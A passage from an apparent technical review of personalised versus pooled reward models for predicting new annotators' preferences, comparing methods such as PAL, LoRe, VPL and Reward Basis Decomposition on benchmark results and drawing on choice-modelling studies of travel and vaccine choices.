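The term with $N$ is the error in the shared part of the model, which only more seen annotators can reduce. The term with $m$ is the error in placing the new annotator. The number of comparisons a new annotator must supply therefore grows with $K$, which may be two or five, and not with $D$, which may be in the thousands. However, the theorem requires very many seen annotators. With 4,096 features, $D^2$ is almost 17 million, so the theorem guarantees nothing for a dataset with ten seen annotators, or even a thousand. It describes how the error scales, but experiments are needed to measure the error's actual size.

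Modelling each person as a combination of reward functions also avoids a weakness of latent class models. Suppose one reward function puts a response 3 points ahead, another puts it 1 point behind, and a new annotator weighs the two equally. The combined reward difference is 1, so the annotator should prefer that response with probability 0.73. In a latent class model, the annotator belongs to one type or the other. As comparisons accumulate, the model usually puts more weight on the type that fits better, and its prediction moves towards 0.95 or 0.27. A model that estimates the annotator's weight on each function can predict 0.73. It still can't represent preferences that no combination of its functions produces. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this limit for annotators who fall outside the range of their model's prototypes.

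### How the designs admit a new annotator

PAL has two versions. In PAL-A, each annotator has an ideal point, which is a weighted average of $K$ prototypes that all annotators share. The weights are non-negative and sum to one. A network maps responses and ideal points into a common space, and the annotator likes a response more the closer it lies to their ideal point. In PAL-B, the ideal varies with the prompt. Each prototype is a function that maps the prompt to a direction, and the reward measures how well the response lines up with the annotator's weighted average of these directions. To add a new annotator to either version, the developer freezes the network and the prototypes and fits the annotator's weights to their comparisons, starting from random values. If there are two prototypes, this means fitting a single free number.

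LoRe uses a simpler model, in which a network gives each response $B$ scores, one from each of $B$ shared reward functions. An annotator's reward is a weighted average of these scores, again with non-negative weights that add up to one. Bose and colleagues point out that PAL-B is a special case of this form. They estimate the shared functions and the seen annotators' weights together by maximum likelihood, with each annotator counting equally however many comparisons they supplied. For a new annotator, they estimate only the weights. Because the weights can't be negative, the model can represent an annotator who dislikes what one function rewards only if another function rewards the opposite. And because the weights always add up to one, the model has no separate way to allow for an annotator who chooses more erratically than others.

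The reward-feature model of Barreto and colleagues has no such constraint. A network computes $d$ features $\phi(x,y)$ of a prompt and response, and annotator $h$ has the reward

$$r_h(x,y) = w_h \cdot \phi(x,y),$$

where the weights $w_h$ can have any sign and size. Once the developer freezes the features, finding a new annotator's weights is a logistic regression, a problem with no false optima in which the fitting procedure could get stuck. But this freedom is risky when histories are short. If the model has 32 features and an annotator has supplied ten comparisons, some set of weights will reproduce almost any ten choices perfectly. A logistic regression without a penalty on large weights then pushes the predicted probabilities towards 0 and 1. Accuracy may survive this, but the log score can suffer badly.

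Variational models estimate a distribution for each annotator instead of a single set of weights. The best-known is Variational Preference Learning (VPL), which Poddar and colleagues introduced in 2024. An encoder network reads an annotator's comparisons and outputs a distribution over a hidden code, which the reward model takes as an extra input. For a new annotator, the developer runs the comparisons through the encoder once and doesn't need to refit anything.

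*Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (Lee, Kweon and colleagues, 2026) combines an encoder with shared reward functions. The encoder turns each of an annotator's comparisons into a normal distribution over positions in a preference space. Multiplying these distributions gives an estimate of the annotator's position, which becomes more certain as comparisons accumulate. Each shared reward function also has a distribution in this space, and it receives more weight the closer its distribution is to the annotator's. When the weighted reward functions disagree about a pair, the model moves its prediction towards 0.5. Computing a new annotator's weights takes 0.6 milliseconds once the language model has read the comparisons, while methods that fit weights by gradient descent take 83 to 114 milliseconds.

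According to *PerSPL* (Xu, Wei and colleagues, 2026), Meta Reward Modeling, the method of *One Adapts to Any*, searches for initial values that a few updates can adapt to any one annotator. For a new annotator, the updates come from that person's comparisons.

In *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, Sun, Xu and Wei (2026) predict a new annotator's preferences without updating the model's parameters. A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, takes the annotator's past comparisons and the next pair as input and outputs a prediction. They analyse a simplified version that gives each past pair's feature difference a plus or minus sign according to the choice, averages the results and applies a matrix learned in training. They prove that this version's predictions stay wrong for some new annotators even after unlimited comparisons, because average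 choices level off as preferences get stronger and a fixed matrix can't correct for this.

The problem appears with a single feature that always differs by one unit between the responses. An annotator whose weight on the feature is 1 produces an average of 0.46, and an annotator whose weight is 4 produces 0.96. A multiplier that correctly turns 0.46 into 1 turns 0.96 into only 2.09 instead of 4, so the model predicts a probability of 0.89 when the true probability is 0.98. Sun and colleagues conclude that choices alone are not enough and add response times, because people decide faster when their preference is strong. Their proof supports a narrower conclusion, because it covers only a single layer of a simplified transformer, and an ordinary logistic regression on the same choices would recover the right weights as comparisons accumulate.

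*P-GenRM* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes annotators in words. A language model reads three of a person's past choices and any preferences the person has stated. It then writes a short description of the person and a weighted scoring rubric for the current prompt, and scores both responses with the rubric. The researchers group these descriptions into 50 clusters, which they call user prototypes. For a new annotator, the system finds the nearest prototype, selects the most similar users within it, and adds scores based on those users' preferences to scores based on the annotator's own.

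### Counterparts in choice modelling

Xu and colleagues classify personalised reward models by whether they account for individual differences by taking the person as an input, fitting personal parameters or using meta-learning. For predicting new annotators' preferences, a model's assumptions about the population they come from matter more than this distinction, and choice modelling is a better guide to those assumptions.

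VPL and Variational Reward Factorization (Lee and colleagues) are closest to mixed logit. They have a prior distribution over annotators, which serves as the mixing distribution, and an encoder that approximates the Bayesian update. PAL, LoRe and the reward-feature model resemble a logit with separate coefficients for each person. They assume no distribution of tastes, so an estimate based on three comparisons is not adjusted towards what is common in the population. Meta Reward Modeling, in-context adaptation and P-GenRM learn a rule for predicting a person's preferences from their history, which has no standard equivalent in choice modelling. Such a rule may approximate Bayes' rule for people like those in the training data, but it has no explicit mixing distribution for a developer to inspect.

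| Design | What stands for an annotator | Counterpart | Forecast without a history |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAL | Weights on prototypes | Free parameters per person | Yes, from the seen annotators' average |
| LoRe | Weights on shared reward functions | Free parameters per person | Not built in; average weights could serve |
| Reward features | Unconstrained weights on learned features | Free parameters per person | Not built in; average weights could serve |
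| VPL | Distribution over a hidden code | Mixing distribution with a posterior | Possible, from the prior |
| Variational Reward Factorization | Distribution over positions in a preference space | Mixing distribution with a posterior | Possible from the prior, but not from the encoder |
| Meta Reward Modeling | Parameters after a few updates | Learned adaptation rule | Possible, from the starting values |
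| In-context adaptation | The comparisons themselves | Learned adaptation rule | None; the simplified model has nothing to average |
| P-GenRM | A written description and rubric, plus similar users | Learned adaptation rule | Only the language model's general judgement |

PAL forecasts a newcomer's preferences by averaging the seen annotators' weights, which produces one average person. The unconditional forecast of a mixture instead averages the predictions for many different people. In the earlier example of two groups with opposite preferences, averaging the weights gives 0.82, while averaging the predictions gives the correct 0.63.

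A developer could get the right figure from PAL or LoRe by predicting with each seen annotator's weights and averaging the predictions, which would treat the seen annotators as a mixing distribution. These papers report personalised models' accuracy on new annotators only after each annotator has made at least one comparison, so the reported accuracies don't show how well either kind of average would work.

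### Results with simulated annotators

Barreto and colleagues defined 13 measurable features of a response, such as its length and its number of adverbs, and constructed annotators who either like or dislike each one, which gives 8,192 possible annotators. They relabelled UltraFeedback, a dataset with about 61,000 training pairs, according to these annotators' tastes. They then tested a reward-feature model with 32 learned features and no access to the original 13 on 500 new annotators. After ten comparisons from each, it predicted their preferences correctly about 70 per cent of the time. Ten comparisons can't identify an annotator exactly, because picking out one of 8,192 equally likely annotators takes at least 13 yes-or-no answers, but they were enough for useful predictions.

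They also refitted the final layer of a pooled model to each new annotator's ten comparisons. This did no better than the pooled model without adaptation, apparently because features learned without knowing who made which choice had lost the dimensions on which people differed. This is the clearest evidence that what a model learns from identified annotators can help with new ones, although the population was constructed to have shared dimensions. The large language models Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o performed at chance when given the ten comparisons in their prompts.

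In a test without constructed features, Barreto and colleagues used publicly available reward models as annotators, eight for UltraFeedback and ten for PersonalLLM. They left one annotator out of training at a time, then gave the model 50 of that annotator's comparisons. They kept only pairs on which at least three annotators disagreed with the majority. The reward-feature model matched or beat the pooled model and its adapted version in most cases. It scored 61.61 per cent on annotators seen in training in a replication of VPL's test, close to the 61.49 per cent that Poddar and colleagues reported.

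*PAL* reports the largest gain for new annotators. Its abstract claims a 36 per cent improvement, meaning 36 percentage points, over the previous best method on Reddit TL;DR, a dataset of choices between summaries of Reddit posts. PAL-B scored 91.63 per cent and P-DPO, a personalised training method by Li and colleagues, scored 55.34. PAL used ten comparisons from each new annotator to fit that person's weights, whereas P-DPO, as Chen and colleagues note, treats all new annotators alike. An ordinary method with no personalisation scored almost the same as P-DPO, at 55.37. The 36-point gap is therefore between a model fitted to each new annotator's choices and models that had no data from that person. For annotators in the training data, where P-DPO personalises too, PAL led by 1.7 points.

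The annotators in this test were real workers with artificial preferences. The seen annotators were the ten workers with the most comparisons, divided into a majority who preferred longer summaries and a minority who preferred shorter ones. For the new annotators, Chen and colleagues took 31 other workers, randomly assigned 70 per cent of them to prefer longer summaries and the rest to prefer shorter ones, and relabelled their choices to match. If the labels follow length strictly, a single comparison shows whether a new annotator prefers longer or shorter summaries, which is all there is to learn about their preferences. This would explain why PAL-B scored 91.63 per cent with ten comparisons and only 91.97 per cent with a hundred.

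The baselines were also weak. Always choosing the longer summary would have been right for about 70 per cent of the new annotators, far more than the 55 per cent that the unadapted methods achieved. PAL's success depended on the version. PAL-A with a fully trained language model scored 90.00 per cent on seen annotators but 73.39 per cent on new ones. With a frozen language model, it scored 50.12 per cent on new annotators, no better than chance.

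Bose and colleagues simulated 1,000 seen and 1,000 new annotators with PersonalLLM, a dataset of about 10,000 prompts, each with eight responses scored by ten reward models. Each simulated annotator was a weighted average of the ten reward models, which is the structure LoRe assumes. In the most diverse population, with nine comparisons from each new annotator, LoRe scored 94.3 per cent on seen annotators and 93.3 per cent on new ones. The pooled model scored 86.3 and 86.4 per cent on the same groups.

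### Results with real annotators

Bose and colleagues used the workers' original choices from Reddit TL;DR, training on 20 annotators and testing on 20 new ones who supplied 50 comparisons each. With 100 training comparisons per seen annotator, LoRe scored 66.2 per cent on new annotators and the pooled model scored 60.0. With 150, the scores were 66.7 and 64.3, so more data closed most of the gap. On PRISM, a dataset of judgements of chatbot answers, they had 643 seen and 643 new annotators, with about four comparisons each. LoRe scored 71.0 on both groups, while the pooled model scored 64.0 on seen annotators and 61.0 on new ones. PAL scored 70.8 on seen annotators but 59.0 on new ones, as one would expect if its weights described only the people it was trained on. However, LoRe's released data preparation has a fault that bears on whether its gains reflect individual preference.

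Two later papers reran the same methods. The table gives their held-out accuracy for new annotators, in per cent, next to the original figures.

| Data | Source | Pooled | VPL | PAL | LoRe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PersonalLLM, most diverse | Bose and colleagues | 86.4 | 86.5 | 86.5 | 93.3 |
| | Lee and colleagues | 90.5 | 86.9 | 89.3 | 88.6 |
| PersonalLLM, least diverse | Bose and colleagues | 93.1 | 92.8 | 91.8 | 96.1 |
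| | Lee and colleagues | 94.6 | 91.5 | 92.8 | 92.5 |
| | Xu and colleagues | 89.0 | 89.8 | 85.2 | 94.0 |
| Reddit TL;DR, 150 per seen annotator | Bose and colleagues | 64.3 | 62.7 | 63.8 | 66.7 |
| | Lee and colleagues | 60.4 | 56.7 | 60.6 | 61.0 |
| | Xu and colleagues | 65.2 | 57.0 | 57.5 | 67.7 |
| PRISM | Bose and colleagues | 61.0 | 58.2 | 59.0 | 71.0 |
| | Lee and colleagues | 60.2 | 58.8 | 60.8 | 59.7 |

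LoRe's ten-point lead over the pooled model on PRISM became a half-point deficit when Lee and colleagues tested it, and its lead on PersonalLLM also disappeared. Lee and colleagues trained a small language model in full, while Bose and colleagues and Xu and colleagues trained LoRe on fixed features from a large reward model. Shared reward functions may help most when the pooled model can't adapt its features. VPL and PAL may have scored low in the runs by Xu and colleagues because both methods used their original, much older language models.

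VPL rarely beats the pooled model for new annotators in any of the three papers. Bose and colleagues also found that VPL and PAL improved little as new annotators supplied more comparisons, whereas LoRe improved steadily. A method whose predictions hardly change with more comparisons isn't locating the annotator within the shared preference structure, even if its architecture allows it to in principle.

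In its own paper, Variational Reward Factorization predicted new annotators' preferences better than the pooled model did. It scored 95.1 per cent against 90.5 on the most diverse version of PersonalLLM, 62.4 against 60.4 on Reddit TL;DR, and 61.6 against 60.2 on PRISM. The lead was almost five points with PersonalLLM's simulated annotators and two points or less with the real annotators in the other two datasets.

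Lee and colleagues also report log scores, averaged over seen and new annotators. On PRISM, the score improved from −0.686 with the pooled model to −0.635 with the variational model. On Reddit TL;DR, with 100 comparisons per seen annotator, it improved from −0.757 to −0.686. Always predicting 0.5 would score −0.693, so the pooled model was overconfident on Reddit TL;DR and did worse than that baseline. Part of the improvement may come from the variational model predicting probabilities closer to 0.5, which a developer could also achieve with a pooled model by shrinking its reward differences.

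In the tests by Xu and colleagues, Meta Reward Modeling scored 69.6 per cent on new annotators on Reddit TL;DR, against 65.2 for the pooled model. On Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from anonymous chatbots, each new annotator supplied 12 comparisons. Meta Reward Modeling scored 77.2, the pooled model 78.1 and LoRe 78.4. These differences are too small to rank the methods, because there were only 571 test comparisons in all.

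Xu and colleagues' method scored 81.0 on the same test. It has the same reward structure as LoRe but also learns from responses nobody has judged. For each annotator, it estimates how a response's score relates to the chance that the annotator prefers it, then labels the responses for which this estimate is confident and adds them to the training data. It improves on LoRe by learning more from the same history.

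Zhang and colleagues report results for 131 users of Chatbot Arena and 720 participants in PRISM, without separating seen from new annotators. With three past choices per person, P-GenRM scored 72.7 per cent on Chatbot Arena and 65.3 on PRISM, compared with 67.2 and 63.3 for a pooled model of the same size. On Chatbot Arena, a version trained with one choice per person scored 59.8 and a version trained with two scored 64.6, both below the pooled model. A fourth choice did not improve the score.

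P-GenRM also allows a direct test of how much similar people contribute, because its score can come from the person's own rubrics, from similar users' preferences or from both:

| Scores averaged | Chatbot Arena | PRISM |
|---|---|---|
| 8 from similar users only | 66.9 | 57.7 |
| 16 from the person's own choices | 73.9 | 66.7 |
| 16 own and 8 from similar users | 75.9 | 68.1 |
| 32 own | 75.6 | 67.7 |
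| 16 own and 16 from similar users | 72.6 | 64.6 |

Predictions based only on similar users' scores are worse than the pooled model's. Adding scores from eight similar users to 16 of the person's own improves predictions by one to two points, but using 32 of the person's own scores works about as well, given standard errors of 0.7 to 1.7 points. Much of the gain could therefore come from averaging more scores. Adding scores from 16 similar users makes the predictions worse.

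To test reward models on new users, Zhang and colleagues used LaMP-QA, a collection of personal questions from online forums. Reward models that had seen three of a user's past interactions helped rank six language models by the quality of their answers. The result was compared with a reference ranking by three language models acting as judges, two of which were also among the six. P-GenRM reached an average rank correlation of 0.638 over three topics, and Qwen3-235B, a general model about thirty times its size, reached 0.619. With six items to rank, the correlation on one topic can't change by less than 0.057, and the two models' totals over the three topics differ by exactly that amount. The reference ranking also came from language models and not from the users.

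Sun and colleagues tested in-context adaptation on data from an experiment in which 42 people chose between pairs of food lotteries. They held out a small group to serve as new people. With choices alone, accuracy for this group was 58.1 per cent after four choices, 62.5 after eight and 63.1 after sixteen. With response times added, it was 60.5, 66.7 and 70.5. Accuracy rose with the number of choices, but the participants had rated every food beforehand, and the model's features came from those ratings. Before the first choice, the model therefore had far more information about each new person than a reward model has about a new annotator.

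Many of the gains with real annotators are small, possibly because of how the data are collected. Chen and colleagues note that many preference datasets come with strict instructions on what counts as a better response, and that the organisers monitor annotators' performance, so the choices reflect the instructions more than the annotators' own tastes. For Pick-a-Pic, a dataset of choices between generated images, they therefore used PAL with a single prototype, which makes it a pooled model. It scored 70.0 per cent on the part of the test set that doesn't overlap with the training data, two points more than the previous best model.

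## The case that one pooled reward model predicts new annotators as well

Small gaps in accuracy between personalised and pooled reward models are hard to interpret, because the two models usually differ in more than the personal part, perhaps in their penalties, training schedules or numbers of parameters. Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, avoid this problem by training one model whose personal part they can switch off. On two datasets of real annotators, the personal part brought no reliable gain in accuracy, even for annotators in the training data.

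### One model with a removable personal part

Reward Basis Decomposition (RBD) has shared reward functions like LoRe's, but it divides each annotator's weights on them into a common part and a deviation. Let $e(x,y)$ be the features of prompt $x$ and response $y$, and let $V$ be a matrix with one column for each of $K$ shared reward functions. The reward for annotator $u$ is

$$r_u(x,y) = e(x,y)^{\top} V(\bar w + \delta_u).$$

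The weights in $\bar w$ are the same for every annotator, and $\delta_u$ contains the differences between annotator $u$'s weights and these shared ones. The product $V\bar w$, which Eldagla and colleagues call the population direction, puts one weight on each feature, as the last layer of a pooled reward model does. Setting every $\delta_u$ to zero therefore leaves a pooled model, and the change in accuracy measures how much the personal part contributes.

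Weights can be negative, so the model can represent annotators with opposite preferences even when $K$ is 1. LoRe needs two opposed reward functions to do this.

Training minimises the Bradley–Terry loss, averaged over all comparisons by the $N$ annotators, plus two penalties:

$$\lambda_{\text{pop}} \lVert V\bar w \rVert^2 + \lambda_{\delta}\, \frac{1}{N} \sum_{u=1}^{N} \lVert V\delta_u \rVert^2 .$$

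The first penalty limits the size of the population direction, and the second pulls each annotator towards it, so an annotator with few comparisons stays near the average. A squared penalty has the same effect as assuming deviations follow a normal distribution around zero. RBD is therefore closer than LoRe or PAL to a mixed logit with normally distributed tastes.

The features are the 4,096 outputs of Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, a public reward model that Eldagla and colleagues kept frozen. They call this model, with its original final layer, the base reward model. Most of their experiments use 200 annotators from Community Alignment, a five-country preference dataset. Each annotator had at least 50 usable comparisons in English, with a median of 225. They also used 1,029 annotators from PRISM, who had about a tenth as many comparisons each. On Community Alignment, they kept whole conversation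 turns out of training, so the model was not trained on the responses in any test turn.

### Switching the personal part off

On Community Alignment, the base reward model ranks 64 per cent of held-out comparisons correctly. RBD ranks about 67 per cent correctly, whether it uses one shared reward function or twenty. Removing the personal terms changes RBD's accuracy by only −0.07 ± 0.19 percentage points, so the whole gain over the base model comes from the population direction.

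These were new comparisons by annotators already in the training data, the task on which personal parameters should do best. The typical annotator had about 135 training comparisons. On both datasets, a direction fitted to one annotator predicted that person's choices no better than a direction fitted to another annotator picked at random.

The penalty on the deviations might have suppressed real differences, especially since tuning selected the largest available value of $\lambda_\delta$. Eldagla and colleagues therefore tried nine values from 0 to 16. Even with no penalty, the personal terms contributed −0.0012 ± 0.0024. This check is weaker than it looks, because training stops once the validation score levels off, which can keep the deviations small even without a penalty. The personal terms also produced no gain when the test was restricted to the 141 annotators with at least 200 comparisons,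 or the 37 with at least 250.

Eldagla and colleagues fitted the model to 140 people, froze $V$ and $\bar w$, and fitted only a deviation for each of the other 60, whom they treated as new annotators.

| Comparisons from each new annotator | Base reward model | Population direction | With a fitted deviation | Effect of the deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.638 | 0.666 | 0.654 | −0.0124 ± 0.0129 |
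| 10 | 0.638 | 0.666 | 0.655 | −0.0114 ± 0.0097 |
| 25 | 0.638 | 0.666 | 0.663 | −0.0034 ± 0.0036 |
| 50 | 0.638 | 0.666 | 0.661 | −0.0053 ± 0.0034 |

The population direction beats the base model by 0.029 on annotators whose data was not used to fit it, about the same margin as for seen annotators. Few-shot adaptation never improves on it. The drop in performance at five comparisons could be chance, since there were only three random seeds, but there is no sign of the gain that an annotator's past comparisons should bring.

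The population direction also hardly depends on which annotators supplied the data. Eldagla and colleagues divided 941 Community Alignment annotators into two halves and fitted a direction to each. The first half's direction scored 0.6697 on the second half's held-out comparisons, while the second half's own direction scored 0.6717. The two directions have quite different weights, with a cosine similarity of 0.37 (identical directions would have 1). The scores they assign nevertheless correlate at 0.92, presumably because many features overlap, so different weights can produce nearly the same ranking.

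The direction works much less well on another dataset. On Community Alignment, a direction fitted to PRISM scored 0.598, below the base model's 0.636, while one fitted to Community Alignment scored 0.705 in the same test. The datasets have different prompts and responses as well as different people, so differences in taste may not explain the drop. But a pooled model that works for new annotators from the same source may fail for annotators from another.

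### Memorising the annotators

Eldagla and colleagues trained LoRe on the same comparisons and features, after correcting the fault in its data preparation. LoRe ranked 99.5 per cent of its training comparisons correctly but 61 per cent of held-out comparisons from the same people, three points below the base model. RBD ranked 72.5 per cent of the training comparisons correctly and 67 per cent of the held-out ones.

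LoRe's result with a single reward function helps to explain this. Each annotator's weights add up to one, so LoRe with one function is a pooled model, and it scores within half a point of the base model. With eight functions, LoRe has 32,768 shared parameters and only about 27,000 training comparisons. If all annotators had the same weights, the eight functions would reduce to one and the extra parameters would have no effect. The extra parameters can memorise comparisons only because the weights can differ between annotators, which lets the model fit a separate direction to each person's choices, including accidental ones. RBD can have just as many functions, but it penalises large deviations.

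LoRe predicted annotators' next comparisons worse than a model that did not use their identities, even though it had a long history for each annotator. This differs from the loss of choice consistency that Hess and van Cranenburgh describe, which occurs only when the forecaster has no history for the person.

Testing on further comparisons by annotators seen in training distinguishes choice consistency from overfitting. If the gain from personalization persists in this test but disappears for annotators without a history, it came from choice consistency, and if it disappears in this test, it came from overfitting. RBD had no measurable gain from personalization in the first place.

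Personal parameters can also work for seen annotators but fail for new ones, even when they have supplied some comparisons. Lee and colleagues tested PReF, the method introduced in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues, 2025). On the most diverse population of simulated annotators in PersonalLLM, PReF scored 94.4 per cent for seen annotators, four points above the pooled model, and 81.1 per cent for new annotators, nine points below it. These simulated annotators do have individual preferences, so the problem is estimating them from a small set of comparisons.

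Starting the estimates from good values reduces the problem. Meta Reward Modeling makes only a few small updates for each annotator, which keeps the weights near their learned starting values, much as RBD's penalty on deviations does. In *One Adapts to Any*, accuracy for new annotators on PRISM fell from 64.9 to 63.1 per cent without the learned start, below the pooled model's 64.2. The table gives held-out accuracy for new annotators, in per cent, averaged over 20 random divisions of the annotators into seen and new.

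| Method | PRISM | Reddit TL;DR, 150 per seen annotator |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled | 64.2 | 68.2 |
| PAL | 61.4 | 66.7 |
| LoRe | 63.1 | 68.8 |
| VPL | 64.0 | 67.9 |
| Group Preference Optimization | 64.2 | 68.6 |
| Meta Reward Modeling | 64.9 | 69.5 |

On PRISM, where the average annotator had six conversations, only Meta Reward Modeling beat the pooled model, by 0.7 points. On Reddit TL;DR, where each new annotator supplied 50 comparisons, three of the five personalised methods beat it, by 0.4 to 1.3 points. Meta Reward Modeling also scored higher, at 65.2 and 69.8, with features from a newer base reward model, but those scores don't separate the benefit of personalisation from that of better features.

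### Controls with planted preferences

RBD's null result could mean that the method can't find individual preferences even when they exist. To check, Eldagla and colleagues built 60 synthetic annotators, each of whom likes some of ten concepts and dislikes others. They made 14,400 comparisons of responses from a shared pool and disagreed on 37 per cent of the distinct pairs. A single direction shared by all annotators scored 52 per cent, while each annotator's own fitted direction scored 91 per cent. Averaged over four runs, an annotator's own direction scored 40 points higher than another annotator's, whereas the difference was about zero with real annotators.

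The synthetic annotators had 240 comparisons each, far more than people in PRISM, so the second control uses real PRISM responses. Eldagla and colleagues took the difference between the features of the chosen and rejected responses, removed the part along one direction, and replaced it with an artificial preference, for that direction in one group of annotators and against it in another. With 15 comparisons per annotator, accuracy rose from 0.54 without the artificial preference to 0.83 with it. Having so few comparisons per person therefore doesn't by itself prevent RBD from finding a preference of this strength.

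The planted preference was very strong, though, at half the length of a typical difference between two responses. As a rough comparison, if such a difference were spread evenly over all 4,096 dimensions, about one sixty-fourth of its length would lie along any one direction, and the planted signal would be about 32 times larger than that component. Real features are not spread evenly. The only other non-zero strength in the experiment was eight times greater. Real annotators could have much weaker preferences that RBD would miss.

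Both controls also assume that a preference is a single direction in the features. A real person may want brevity in one kind of conversation and detail in another, and a fixed set of weights on these features may not capture that. The features may also have lost the relevant information. They come from a reward model trained without regard to who made each choice, and Barreto and colleagues found that such features no longer distinguished the tastes of simulated annotators. The PRISM control can't detect this loss, because Eldagla and colleagues added the preference after the network had computed the features.

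Eldagla and colleagues accept these limits. They claim only that RBD recovered no useful personal signal with one backbone and two datasets, not that annotators lack individual preferences.

### Pooled models in other comparisons

Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues (2025), in *SynthesizeMe!*, chose test data on which personalisation should matter. They kept prompts that a language model rated as open to personal taste, and pairs of responses on which five language-model judges strongly disagreed. On the PRISM part of this benchmark, a pooled model built on Llama 3.1 8B scored 64.3 per cent, compared with 58.2 for VPL, 56.5 for Group Preference Optimization and 54.2 for PAL.

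This comparison favours the pooled model because it also trained on the unfiltered data, including the test annotators' earlier comparisons. Ryan and colleagues ran a fairer comparison by giving the pooled model a written persona of each annotator, inferred from that person's past choices. On PRISM, accuracy fell from 64.3 to 63.1 per cent with the 8-billion-parameter model and rose from 63.5 to 64.0 per cent with a 70-billion-parameter one, both within the margin of error.

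Other comparisons have the opposite fault, a weak pooled model. For new annotators on Reddit TL;DR, the pooled model of Xu and colleagues scored three points lower than the one in *One Adapts to Any*. That difference is more than twice the gain from Meta Reward Modeling in the table above. Xu and colleagues also used simulated annotators with HelpSteer2, a dataset of human-rated responses. Their pooled model scored 63.2 per cent for new annotators, while the base reward model scored 67.4 without further training. Their own method scored 71.2, eight points above the pooled model but less than four above the base model.

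Some papers don't compare their personalised model with a pooled model trained on the same people. In *Rethinking Personalized Generation* (2026), a personalised ranking model picked better answers than four general reward models on all nine datasets. The general models had not been fitted to those datasets, so we can't tell from their scores how much of the lead depended on knowing the individual.

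The most a personal model can gain over a pooled one depends on the annotators. *When Personalization Meets Reality* (2025) defines the "room for personalization" as the gap between a pooled model's accuracy and the consistency of each person's choices. Among the five most active Reddit TL;DR annotators, the majority's choice matched the individual's 81 to 87 per cent of the time. The dataset has no repeated questions, so the paper uses surveys to estimate that human consistency is at most 90 per cent. On these figures, a pooled model that always predicted the majority's choice would leave only 3 to 9 points to gain. In the paper's test on these annotators, all the methods performed about equally well except one that showed a language model some of the person's past choices. Personal models gained far more on synthetic data with deliberately opposed preferences.

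Personal weights may help more in predicting judgements of pictures than of text. *Personalize at Test Time* (2026) uses nearly the same division into shared weights and personal deviations as RBD, but for 631 people who chose between generated images in Pick-a-Pic. With 31 to 60 training comparisons per person, the model scored 77.1 per cent on held-out comparisons, against 69.3 per cent with one set of weights for everybody. The gain ranged from 5.5 to 7.9 points across people with shorter and longer histories. Most studies of text with real annotators have found much smaller gains, and Chen and colleagues had considered a single prototype sufficient for Pick-a-Pic.

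Everyone in that test had also appeared in the training data, so the gain may not carry over to new annotators. The test also held out individual comparisons, and Pick-a-Pic users often make several choices in a row for the same prompt, so similar pictures may have appeared in both training and test data. That would help the personal weights, but it is unclear how much of the gain depends on this overlap.

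Nearly all of these results are accuracies, which can miss real differences between annotators. In *PEBS*, Raj (2026) fitted a personal slope and offset for each of 1,394 PRISM annotators to convert a pooled model's reward into that person's ratings on a scale from 0 to 100. The less certain these personal values were, the more strongly Raj pulled them towards the population average. The typical error on held-out ratings fell by 8.6 per cent, but accuracy on pairs stayed at 68.3 per cent because the personal values did not change the ranking of the responses.

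The log score did improve, moving 5.7 per cent closer to zero, with most of the gain coming from a minority of annotators. Offsets cancel out of a comparison, so this gain must come from the slope, which determines how strongly a difference in reward affects a person's choice. RBD's deviations could capture differences in slope without changing the accuracies that Eldagla and colleagues report. A pooled model may therefore rank responses for a new annotator as well as a personal model does, but still be too confident, or not confident enough, about what that person will choose.

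## Evidence from travel and vaccine choices, with and without a person's history

Tests of personalised reward models rarely show how well the models predict new annotators' preferences without a history. In choice modelling, Hess and van Cranenburgh fitted mixtures to records of people's trips and to survey choices between vaccines, then predicted further choices with and without each person's earlier ones. The history affected the predictions far more than the type of mixture did.

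### Two datasets, divided by person

The first dataset contains 11,022 trips that a smartphone app recorded for 373 people, who travelled by car, bus, rail, taxi or bicycle or on foot. Each person contributed 14 to 50 trips, with a median of 27. The models use the travel times and costs of the available modes to predict which one a person chose for each trip. The second dataset comes from a survey early in the COVID-19 pandemic, in which 2,147 people in the UK made six choices each. Each choice had five options: waiting for a free dose of either of two hypothetical vaccines, paying a fee for either one, or no vaccination.

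Hess and van Cranenburgh randomly divided the people into five groups and fitted every model five times, leaving out a different group each time. The people left out correspond to new annotators. The others correspond to seen annotators, and their last four trips or sixth vaccine choice served as a separate test. The results below are averages over the five runs.

The benchmark is a plain logit for trips and a nested logit for vaccines. The nested logit allows the four vaccine options to be closer substitutes for one another than for no vaccination. Hess and van Cranenburgh compared seven mixtures per dataset with these benchmarks. Some were mixed logits with standard taste distributions, some were latent class models with three classes, and others were flexible mixed logits, which spread probability over 5,000 points and so make few assumptions about the shape of the taste distribution.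 Some versions also used people's age, sex and income. They estimated every mixture twice, once with the panel likelihood and once with the single-choice likelihood.

### New people without a history

All fourteen panel mixtures fitted their training data much better than the benchmarks. The table breaks down this gain, in log-likelihood points, for the versions without personal characteristics. Realised heterogeneity is $H^* - E$, where $H^*$ is the ceiling and $E$ is the amount lost through panel estimation.

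| Data and mixture | Fit gain | Choice consistency | Ceiling | Given away | Realised heterogeneity | Usable share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trips, mixed logit | 986 | 1,114 | 115 | 243 | −128 | −13% |
| Trips, latent class | 684 | 717 | 257 | 290 | −32 | −5% |
| Trips, flexible mixed logit | 1,057 | 1,071 | 230 | 243 | −14 | −1% |
| Vaccines, mixed logit | 1,475 | 1,375 | 167 | 67 | 100 | 7% |
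| Vaccines, latent class | 1,280 | 1,225 | 224 | 169 | 55 | 4% |
| Vaccines, flexible mixed logit | 1,640 | 1,501 | 283 | 144 | 139 | 8% |

The usable share is realised heterogeneity as a percentage of the fit gain. It ranges from −18 to 8 per cent across all fourteen mixtures, and consistency accounts for the rest of the gain. For trips, the share is negative on average for all seven mixtures, so they predicted single trips worse than a plain logit even in their own training data. The flexible mixed logit came closest to zero, with a positive share in two of the five runs.

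A person's earlier choices give little information about any one later choice. Under the mixed logits, each choice after a person's first adds about 0.15 nats of consistency in the trip data and 0.20 in the vaccine data, roughly a tenth of the theoretical maximum. But a training set holds about 300 travellers with some 25 trips each, so the total is more than a thousand nats.

The next table gives the predictions for new people, again without a history.

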